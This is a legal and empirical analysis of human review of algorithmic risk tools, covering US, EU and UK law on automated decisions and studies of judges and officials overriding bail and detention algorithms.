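A 2026 dispute concerned whether human review can keep a tool outside the stricter federal rules on AI. Those rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, also known as M-25-21. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil liberties or safety.

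Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, train its operators and monitor the results. Someone who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment. People affected by its use must have access to human review and, when appropriate, an appeal. If the AI does not comply, the agency must stop using it, though the agency's chief AI officer can waive particular requirements. Under the memorandum, some uses are high-impact by default, but an agency can decide otherwise if it records the decision in writing.

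The Department of Homeland Security does not consider several of its AI tools high-impact, on the grounds that its staff do not rely fully on the tools' output when they decide or act, according to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026). Emily Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, criticises this reasoning, which appears in the department's inventory of AI uses.

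One of the department's entries covers surveillance towers that detect people, vehicles and animals and alert border agents when a detection is probably a person. The department does not class the towers as high-impact, arguing that the AI only signals that something it was trained to recognise is there. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

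The department has a reasonable case about arrests, because agents who reach the spot can see whether the tower has detected a person or a cow. Froude has the better case about where agents go, if they have little besides the alert to guide them. Froude also argues more broadly that an output always becomes part of the basis for what people do next, because they cannot forget it once they have seen it. This broader argument goes too far, because the word "principal" would exclude nothing if any influence were enough.

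The memorandum does not let the department rely on human review alone, either. AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", and the phrase "a principal basis" implies that a decision can have more than one. The federal Office of Personnel Management proposes a sensible test in its hiring guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Under this test, an output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Merely having an official approve the output would not be enough, but an agency could try to meet the test with records of what its officials examined and how often they reached a different conclusion.

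M-25-21 may not cover the ICE detention tool. It excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and Koulish and Evans describe the tool as a points system whose weights and cut-offs ICE set itself. The rules on high-impact AI could therefore apply to a camera that distinguishes people from cattle but not to a tool that recommends detaining people.

### What happens without the tool

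If an agency scraps a bad tool, the same officials must decide without it. Evidence that people make a tool's predictions worse does not show that they would do better alone. Suppose officials deciding alone make 30 errors in every 100 cases, officials with a tool make 25, and the tool alone makes 22. Overrides do harm here, since officials would make three fewer errors if they always followed the tool, but removing the tool would add five. Green accepts that advice from an algorithm can improve people's predictions even when they are usually wrong to depart from it.

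The ICE case partly supports this reply. New York supervisors were already detaining many low-risk people against the tool's recommendation in the spring of 2017, so abandoning the tool then would have removed an obstacle to detention. The tool also produced records. The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained them through a freedom of information request, and researchers used them to trace the change in policy. An informal instruction to detain nearly everyone would have been harder to detect.

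Chugh (2022) goes further and argues that risk tools can improve due process for detained immigrants. That is plausible for a tool that shows officers when detention is unnecessary, but ICE removed that function from its tool in 2017.

Another reply is that a weak check may still catch gross errors. An official who is worse than a model at estimating risk can still notice that the record belongs to another man with the same name. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect overrode many of their tool's errors. Officials are much less likely to notice that a risk estimate of 12 per cent should have been 20, because both figures look reasonable.

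Officials' ability to catch errors is a good reason to keep human review once an agency has a tool, but it doesn't justify adopting the tool. Suppose an agency would wrongly detain 80 people a year if it followed every recommendation, and officials catch a quarter of those errors, leaving 60. If officials deciding without the tool would have wrongly detained 50, adopting it has led to 10 more wrongful detentions a year, even though overrides prevented 20.

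The least proven part of Green's argument is that agencies adopt worse tools because officials can override them. The documents Green collected show agencies, vendors and courts citing human discretion to defend a tool, but not that they would have rejected the tool without that discretion.

### When to remove a tool

The best evidence for removing a tool would come from a trial that randomly assigned similar cases to officials with and without it. If decisions with the tool were worse, the agency could first try to improve the overrides, for instance by asking officials to record their own view before they see the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this helped. If officials with enough time, training and authority still did worse with the tool than without it, the agency should remove it.

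Better overrides cannot fix errors that officials never see. A border agent can dismiss a false alert but cannot correct a tower's failure to detect someone. More accurate decisions also would not answer an objection to using an algorithm at all. If Sabera is right that the state must not punish people based on predictions, courts should stop using a sentencing tool even if judges override it perfectly.

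It also makes sense to remove a recommendation that no longer depends on what the tool is supposed to measure. Before February 2015, ICE released between 50 and 70 per cent of people in New York whom the tool rated low risk for both danger and flight. After the tool stopped recommending release, ICE released fewer than 5 per cent of them. Officers could still use the ratings to judge risk, but the recommendation added only pressure to detain. ICE could restore the release recommendation and test whether officers follow it. If ICE refuses, it should at least remove the recommendation to detain, although officers might still detain nearly everyone.

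## What the law requires of the person who can override

Legislators and judges in Europe and the United States have relied heavily on the power to override, though critics doubt that it protects many people. Suppose a woman at a police station plays an officer a voicemail in which her former husband names the street she walks home along and promises to be there on Friday with a knife. The officer ticks the risk form's box for threats, but the form has no box for a threat that specifies a time and place. The tool rates her as low risk. The officer doesn't change the rating, gives her a phone number and sends her home.

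Whether the officer has broken the law depends on three separate questions: whether somebody must have the power to override the tool, whether that person must use that power when there is good reason to, and whether officials must use it consistently, so that a woman's protection does not depend on who is on duty. A police force can give every officer the power to override and still leave her unprotected if nobody has to use it.

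### When a decision counts as automated

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Organisations may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

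Most police work falls under a separate EU directive. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides at least a right to human intervention.

These rules apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so they would protect hardly anybody if an official could take a decision outside them by clicking "accept". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, quotes European guidance under which a reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". The ICO wrote in 2019 that reviewers must also weigh up and interpret a recommendation, and should not apply it routinely.

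Reviewers should also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). An American immigration officer whose supervisor keeps reversing decisions to release people might well lack that confidence. The ICO also warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

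A high rate of agreement proves little by itself. If a tool is right in 97 cases out of 100, a careful reviewer should agree with it about 97 times, but a careless one will agree just as often. The regulator therefore has to look at what each reviewer did before agreeing.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a different way of avoiding Article 22. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms, kept the weights secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

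The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to start, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people would have nobody to question about the score, because the credit agency would deny having decided anything and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

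Police ratings can pass from one official to another in a similar way. A Spanish judge cited VioGén's rating when refusing Stefany González Escarramán a restraining order, so the rating had arguably become part of the decision. But the SCHUFA ruling is an imperfect precedent because it concerned contracts and a score that SCHUFA calculated automatically, whereas a police officer fills in VioGén's form and may raise the result. The CJEU also did not specify how much reliance counts as drawing strongly on a score. A lender that turns down nearly everyone with a bad score clearly does so, but a judge who follows a police rating in 60 per cent of cases might not.

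### The power to override under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between the "provider", which develops a system, and the "deployer", which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able, in any particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

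Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a police force, to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the officer with the voicemail had 40 other cases that day and half an hour's training on the tool, the force would struggle to show that it had met this duty.

Neither article obliges the officer to override in a given case. Under Article 14, it is enough that the officer can raise the rating. A system that locked the rating at low would be unlawful, but one that officers could correct and never did might comply, at least in its design.

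Spain's ban on lowering a VioGén rating seems to conflict with Article 14, because the power to reverse an output presumably includes lowering a rating as well as raising it. The interior ministry could reply that overseers need these abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and that oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Preventing careless cuts in a woman's protection serves that purpose.

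Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation. If a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out that this right covers decisions a human makes based on an AI output, which usually fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The woman could therefore ask why the police had treated her as low risk, even though an officer had approved the rating.

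These duties depend on whether a tool is high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include tools that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming the victim of a crime, as VioGén does (European Union, 2024). It also lists tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending, so a tool that rated the man would probably count as well.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on what a system is for, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk list by adding human involvement. The US Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, cited human review as a reason not to class some of its tools as high-impact. Under the Commission's draft, a provider may exempt a system that only does narrow procedural or preparatory work, but never one that profiles people. Estimating a woman's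 danger from facts about her and her husband very likely counts as profiling. The guidelines will not bind the courts even in their final form, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them.

VioGén could still fall outside the Act if it isn't an AI system. The definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs from the inputs it receives, and the European Commission notes that not all automated decision-making software does this. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules people have written. VioGén does not learn from new cases, but it could still be an AI system, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists expert systems alongside machine learning among the technologies that can make up one. A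 police force that uses a cruder tool, such as a simple points table, may avoid all of these duties, though that would be a strange result.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The July amendment postponed Articles 14 and 26 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. It did not change the date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
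| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| Compliance for high-risk systems that public authorities put into service before 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly on or after 2 December 2027 |

The right to an explanation probably helps nobody yet, although it appears to be in force already. Under the amended Article 111, the Act does not apply to operators of a high-risk system that was in service before the high-risk chapter applies, unless the system's design later changes significantly. Any such system that an official uses today is already in service, so the exemption seems to cover every decision made with one until December 2027, and many decisions by public bodies until August 2030.

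The transition could matter in Spain, where the interior minister has announced a new VioGén assessment with additional indicators. If VioGén is an AI system and the government introduces the new assessment before 2 December 2027, the police will have until August 2030 to comply. If the government introduces it on or after that date and the change is significant, the duties will apply immediately. A government that wanted to delay the duties for as long as possible would therefore have a reason to introduce the assessment before the deadline and then leave it unchanged for nearly three years, even if officers found serious gaps in it.

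### What *Ligue des droits humains* requires of reviewers

The fullest European ruling on how officials must review a machine's output is the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), in which a Belgian human rights group challenged the screening of air passengers. An EU directive requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to a special unit in each country. The unit's computers compare the data with police databases and with criteria that suggest involvement in terrorism or serious crime. If a passenger matches, a member of staff must check the match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. The court upheld the system on strict conditions.

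The court had good reason to be strict. The campaign group EDRi reports in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that, by the European Commission's own assessment, the automated analysis wrongly identified five out of six of the people it flagged. A reviewer who approved every match would therefore be wrong about most of them. Careful reviewers should override more than 80 per cent of the matches here, though that rate would look alarming in a bail court.

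The CJEU's ruling sometimes requires staff to override the computer. They may not pass on a match if their review finds no reasonable suspicion that the passenger is involved in terrorism or serious crime. They must also hold it back if they have reason to believe that the automated process has produced a discriminatory result. The authorities that receive matches must consider the reviewer's conclusion and, where applicable, prefer it to the computer's. The AI Act has no equivalent duty to override, because Article 14 gives officials the power to reject an output but does not require them to use it.

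The court also required governments to give reviewers clear and precise rules, both to protect passengers' fundamental rights and to guarantee "a uniform administrative practice" that does not discriminate. Each unit must set objective criteria for deciding whether a match is sound and whether the automated process is discriminatory. It must also keep records of its reviews so that others can check whether the reviews were lawful.

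An invented example shows how much the choice of reviewer could matter. Suppose the computer flags 600 passengers, 500 of them wrongly, and two reviewers each receive half of the wrong matches. The first clears 90 per cent of these innocent passengers and sends 25 on to the police. The second clears 50 per cent and sends 125. All 500 receive a human review, but those assigned to the second reviewer are five times as likely to be investigated further.

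Passengers must be able to understand how the computer's criteria and the reviewers' criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. But if a passenger sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision. The passenger must also be able to examine them, unless state security is at stake. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads this as a requirement to notify the people affected, who might otherwise never learn that a computer had flagged them.

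The CJEU also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weights without human intervention or review. One reason was that individual review may become pointless if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger. Stable criteria give the reviewer something to check, though they don't guarantee a good review.

The ruling has a serious gap for the woman with the voicemail. It requires individual review only of positive matches, so nobody has to recheck a passenger the computer has cleared. This is like Spain's one-way rule in reverse, since reviewers protect people from false positives but do nothing about false negatives. The limit is reasonable for airline passengers, because having staff examine everyone on every flight would be far more intrusive. But in domestic violence cases, it would leave the most dangerous mistakes unchecked.

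The judgment interprets a directive on air travel and does not govern VioGén. But its reasoning rests partly on rights to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, which apply much more widely in EU law, so a lawyer could reasonably ask a court to extend it. The requirement for objective criteria would be the easiest part to extend, because a police force that lets officers raise a rating has little excuse for not telling them what to look for.

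### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling.

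Article 22B still restricts solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Organisations can automate most other significant decisions if they follow Article 22C, which requires them to tell people about the decision and to let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The ICO describes the reform as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026). This change leaves someone in immediate danger less protected, because they can challenge a decision only after it is made.

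Police follow parallel rules in sections 50A to 50D of the UK Parliament's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018). These cover only decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. A decision to give a woman the lowest level of protection could well qualify, but a force might argue that it left her position unchanged. Police may also skip the usual safeguards for reasons such as preventing crime, provided they reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

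The same Act sets an easier test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an intelligence officer could have intervened but never looked. A police officer who did the same would probably fail the test for police, which requires some real use of judgement.

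Parliament left "meaningful" largely undefined. Under Article 22D, ministers can, with the approval of both Houses, make regulations that specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. The police rules contain the same power. A minister could use it to say that involvement by an official who sees only a score does not count, or to accept a fairly cursory review.

In the meantime the best guide is the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which the regulator published for consultation on 31 March. The consultation closed on 29 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*, 2026), and the guidance was still a draft in June. It covers the general rules, and the ICO directs police to separate guidance on law enforcement.

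According to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, the draft requires a reviewer to look at the case while the decision can still change, have the power to change it, and have suitable training. The law firm Stevens & Bolton (2026) emphasises real authority and an understanding of the system. Inside Privacy adds that involvement must be active rather than token. A reviewer could meet all these conditions and still be wrong about the case, because they concern how the reviewer works, not the conclusion reached.

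The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations put meaningful human involvement into practice inconsistently. The ICO's *What is ADM* gives the example of an insurance premium. Producing a risk score is profiling, but basing someone's premium on that score without meaningful human involvement is automated decision-making. The same reasoning would apply if a police officer's software turned every low score into a low level of protection.

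Articles 22A to 22D do not require reviewers to treat similar cases alike, but English courts have addressed uneven discretion under other laws. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against a force that used facial recognition in public places. The force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. An officer checked every match, but the court held that this did not satisfy the force's duty under equality law, and observed that people also make mistakes about identity. A force could not prevent uneven decisions by forbidding officers to depart from a tool, because of the rule against fettering discretion, so it would have to leave them a choice and give them some guidance on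 making it.

### Sentencing and business decisions in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Its best-known ruling, *State v. Loomis*, is the COMPAS case that Green criticises, and it binds only Wisconsin courts. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and gave him six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not check the formula because it was secret, and that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence.

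The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments but limited what judges may do with the scores. Judges may use them to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to set the conditions of supervision, and to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, though a score may not be the determining factor in that assessment. They may not use the scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long.

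This line is hard to apply. Suppose two men would both normally go to prison, and the judge diverts one because of his low score. The other man has a high score and goes to prison. The judge has not formally used the high score against him, but the man would be in the community if his score had been low.

Wisconsin judges must also explain which factors other than the score independently support the sentence. New Jersey requires judges to give reasons when they depart from the recommendation. Wisconsin's rule protects better against thoughtless agreement, because a judge who follows the score still has to find other reasons for the sentence. But the rule is easy to satisfy, since a judge who has already settled on six years can nearly always point to the defendant's record.

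The court expected some overriding. It quoted guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department predicting that staff would disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not account for. The department encouraged staff to use their professional judgement in those cases. The court did not say which circumstances would justify an override, or require judges to treat the same circumstances alike.

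California defines human involvement much more precisely, though its definition applies to businesses and not to police or courts. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules place extra duties on businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, a human in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education, lending and health care. Businesses that already use the technology for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

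To keep a decision outside these rules, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret and use the technology's output. That person must review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A landlord's employee who sees only a red or green light next to an applicant's name would not qualify, even with full authority to override the recommendation.

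This test is stricter than only requiring that someone have the power to override, because the employee has to do some work on each case. But if the employee studies an application and refuses it for a foolish reason, the business still avoids the extra duties because a human made the decision. The applicant may then get a poor decision and have fewer rights to challenge it.

### The officer who kept the low rating

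The officer with the voicemail had the power to raise the woman's rating, heard the evidence and decided not to. That is probably enough to make the decision human under European and British data protection law. The officer would also meet California's definition if it applied to police. A colleague who accepted the same rating without playing the voicemail would leave the woman in just as much danger on Friday, but a regulator could treat that decision as automated.

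Her better argument in Europe, including the UK, is the duty to protect victims. The officer knew of a specific threat to an identified person at a particular time and place. In the Spanish judgment on Escarramán's death, a low rating did not excuse the state. The duty would come close to requiring the officer to override the rating, or at least to give her some protection beyond a phone number. An American woman would have a much weaker claim. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a mother had no right under the Constitution's due process clause to have police enforce a restraining order against her husband, who had taken and killed their three daughters. State law might still help her, but federal constitutional law generally does not require police to protect people from private violence.

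Suppose that another officer in the same station hears a similar voicemail that week and raises the victim's level. In the EU, the first woman could cite *Ligue des droits humains* and argue that the force should have given both officers the same criteria. In England, she could cite *Bridges* and argue that the force left too much to each officer's discretion. Both arguments extend rulings about other technologies, and neither is certain to succeed. In the United States, she would need much more than a contrast between two officers. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a death sentence despite statistics showing racial disparities in Georgia, because McCleskey had not proved that anyone in his case acted with a discriminatory purpose.

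These laws would not help the two officers decide who was right. Article 14 of the AI Act does not list good reasons for overriding, and UK ministers can define human involvement but not good judgement. California requires only that reviewers act on their own analysis. An official could override because of a rare and decisive fact, or out of caution or compassion, and comply with all three. Discrimination law rules out some reasons, and courts can strike down irrational decisions, but all four competing views on overriding are largely compatible with those limits.

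*Ligue des droits humains* comes closer to a definition, because "reasonable suspicion" gives reviewers a standard for rejecting a match. Spain also limits the reasons for an override by requiring a sign that the form does not reflect, but it is unclear whether the voicemail meets that requirement. One officer could say that the box for threats already covers it, while another could say that the box leaves out the details of a knife, a street and a day. If the first officer is right, the voicemail gives Spanish police no power to raise the rating.

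## Do overrides make decisions more accurate?

A legal power to override a model does little good if officials are usually wrong when they use it. Whether they are wrong can be hard to check, because the decision itself often prevents anyone from getting the evidence needed to judge it. An agency therefore often can't just count how many of its staff's overrides turned out well.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

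Suppose a tool recommends jailing 100 defendants, but a judge releases 40 of them. Within a year, 8 of the 40 have committed a new offence. The other 60 are in jail, so nobody learns what they would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues faced this problem, called the selective labels problem, in New York. It means the judge's record can be interpreted in opposite ways.

| | If the judge chose well | If the judge chose badly |
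|---|---|---|
| Released defendants who offended | 8 of 40 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Jailed defendants who would have offended | 30 of 60 (50%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Whole group, if all had gone free | 38 of 100 | 14 of 100 |

The court's files would look the same in both columns because they contain only the first row. In the left column, the judge released the safer defendants. In the right column, the judge released the riskier ones and jailed the rest for little reason. Releasing 40 defendants at random would have led to about 15 new offences in the first case and about 6 in the second, so a result of 8 could be very good or worse than chance.

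Overrides are even harder to assess when a judge jails someone the tool would have released, because no one can observe what that person would have done had they been free.

Police protection causes a similar problem. Officers who rate a woman as high risk may then prevent an attack by protecting her, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

Researchers could fill these gaps with assumptions, but the answer would then depend almost entirely on what they assumed. Angelova and colleagues tried this with bail records from an American city, assuming first that none of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved and then that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on the assumption.

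### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

The team then got a much narrower answer. The city, an unnamed large one in the mid-Atlantic region, has a points-based tool that rates defendants from 1 to 6 on two scales, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 on the new-arrest scale, about 16 per cent of defendants. The records cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020.

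The judges could override the tool for any reason, and they did so in 18 per cent of cases. They rejected 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain. The tool still influenced their decisions, as release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

To measure whether these departures helped, the researchers first had to separate skill from leniency. A judge who releases 95 per cent of defendants will usually see more trouble than one who releases 70 per cent, without being any worse at predicting it. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, the algorithm's imaginary counterpart released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is then

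misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would have released.

"Misconduct" here means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but releases more or fewer of them, gets a result of zero. A positive result means the judge's departures from the algorithm led to a worse choice of whom to release.

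The court's files contain the first rate but not the second, because judges jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released. To estimate the second, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which, as in New York, gives every judge similar defendants almost at random. Among defendants below a given score, one judge might release 85 per cent, another 92 per cent and another 99 per cent. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to 100 per cent. The end of the line estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below that score had been released. Many judges release nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the line doesn't have to extend far beyond the data.

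On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. The *Review of Economic Studies* version reports the same split. About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly all.

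The study measures the net effect of each judge's overrides, so it does not show that 90 per cent of overrides were wrong. A judge in the worse group may have correctly overridden the algorithm in several cases because of facts it lacked, then undone the benefit with a larger number of bad guesses.

The researchers estimate that if the judges had released everybody, the misconduct rate would have been 14.7 per cent, lower than the 15.9 per cent among the people they did release. More people would still have misbehaved, because the judges released only about 83 per cent of defendants. Of every 1,000 defendants, about 132 were released and misbehaved, and releasing all 1,000 would have raised that to about 147. The lower rate shows how poorly the judges chose whom to jail, since the jailed defendants seem to have been, if anything, slightly safer than the rest.

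The judges may have cared about something other than the average misconduct rate, although the law in this city told them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, with similar results. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

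However, human judgement was unlikely to do well in this setting. Judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. Supporters of individual judgement want officials to listen to people, which these judges hardly did. Their overrides are good evidence about second-guessing a tool from paperwork, but weaker evidence about decisions that follow a real conversation.

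### What the better judges did differently

The more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Years of experience, political party and a law degree also made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the skilled group. The only characteristic that did was a career in law enforcement. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group, but the data can't establish why.

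The "skilled" group includes every judge except those with at least a 90 per cent chance of being worse than the algorithm, so it probably includes a few who were slightly worse. As a group, the skilled judges still cut the misconduct rate by 1.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, while the others raised it by 3.5.

The skilled and less skilled judges treated the facts the tool uses in much the same way. For each group, the researchers trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions from those facts, and the two models performed almost identically, a little worse than the tool. The skilled judges did better than their model and the less skilled judges did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups must come mainly from how they used information the tool did not have.

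Some of that information was in the pretrial report. Less skilled judges were more reluctant to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, although these notes did predict misconduct. They set money bail more often, while the skilled judges more often set conditions such as treatment for drug or alcohol problems.

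The less skilled judges also overreacted when a defendant came to court for a homicide, a rape or another very serious offence committed while on release in a different case. Such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant, yet over the following four shifts these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, with no detectable change in misconduct among the people they released. The skilled judges' release rate hardly changed.

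Angelova and colleagues also surveyed 28 of the judges. Those in the skilled group said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford. These answers fit the court records, though judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately.

Both groups overrode equally often, so a limit on the number of overrides would have restrained them equally. Virginia's 15 per cent guideline for pretrial officers has this weakness, because it would block overrides by an officer with unusually good judgment as readily as overrides by one who distrusts people for not having a telephone.

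### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial can avoid the rota and the extended line by randomising when officials see a tool. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with the Public Safety Assessment, the tool from C.W.'s bail case. Court commissioners, who decide on bail there, saw the tool's scores and a recommendation in a random half of first hearings. They chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the person leave without paying.

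Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed an interim set of 1,891 cases. They count a decision as an error if it gives a signature bond to somebody who goes on to offend, or demands cash from somebody who would not have offended on a signature bond. The second kind of error cannot be observed directly, but because of randomisation the researchers can measure how much it changes. An invented example with 1,000 people in each half shows how.

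| | Tool hidden | Tool shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, no offence | 600 | 590 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 270 |

People were assigned to the two halves at random, so each half contains about the same number who would not offend on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number. If it is 800, 200 people faced needless cash bail when the tool was hidden and 210 when it was shown. If it is 700, the figures are 100 and 110. Either way, showing the tool added 10 needless demands for cash. It also prevented 10 missed offences, so the total number of errors stayed the same.

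The real trial had similar results. Showing commissioners the recommendation did not significantly change their overall error rate or the rate of either kind of error. They also did not become reliably better at knowing when to reject it.

The paper says the commissioners went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases, but that figure comes from the half of cases in which they had not seen it, so it measures disagreements rather than overrides. In the half where they saw it, the counts in the 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues imply that they departed from it in about 24 per cent of cases. They rejected 48 per cent of the recommendations for cash bail and 11 per cent of those for a signature bond, close to the 54 and 12 per cent in the mid-Atlantic city.

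The researchers also asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. It never did, so they could only calculate a range of possible answers. Even so, the tool would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the commissioners did. If needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offence, the evidence favours the commissioners. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, the evidence did not clearly favour either, even when they treated a missed offence as 100 times as bad as needless cash bail.

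This result can be consistent with the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies compare different things. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, which tests how well its scores rank defendants. The Wisconsin comparison used the tool's actual recommendations, which also depend on the cut-off for recommending cash bail. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the commissioners on their own imposed it in about 25 per cent. A tool with a low cut-off will recommend cash bail needlessly in many cases even if it ranks people well. Part of the commissioners' advantage may therefore come from correcting for a cut-off that local officials had set too low, a problem the county could also have fixed by raising the cut-off.

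Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for the best rule for when to follow the tool. The best rule they found was to follow it only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales, and the benefit was tiny. They also tested a language model, Llama 3, in place of the tool, and it too did worse than the commissioners. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current systems, so this result is weak evidence of what a model could do now.

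The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found that the tool changed some decisions. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the tool, compared with 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Among all defendants, 28 per cent committed a new offence when the commissioner saw the tool and 27 per cent when the commissioner did not, a gap well within chance. Missed court dates and days in jail did not change either.

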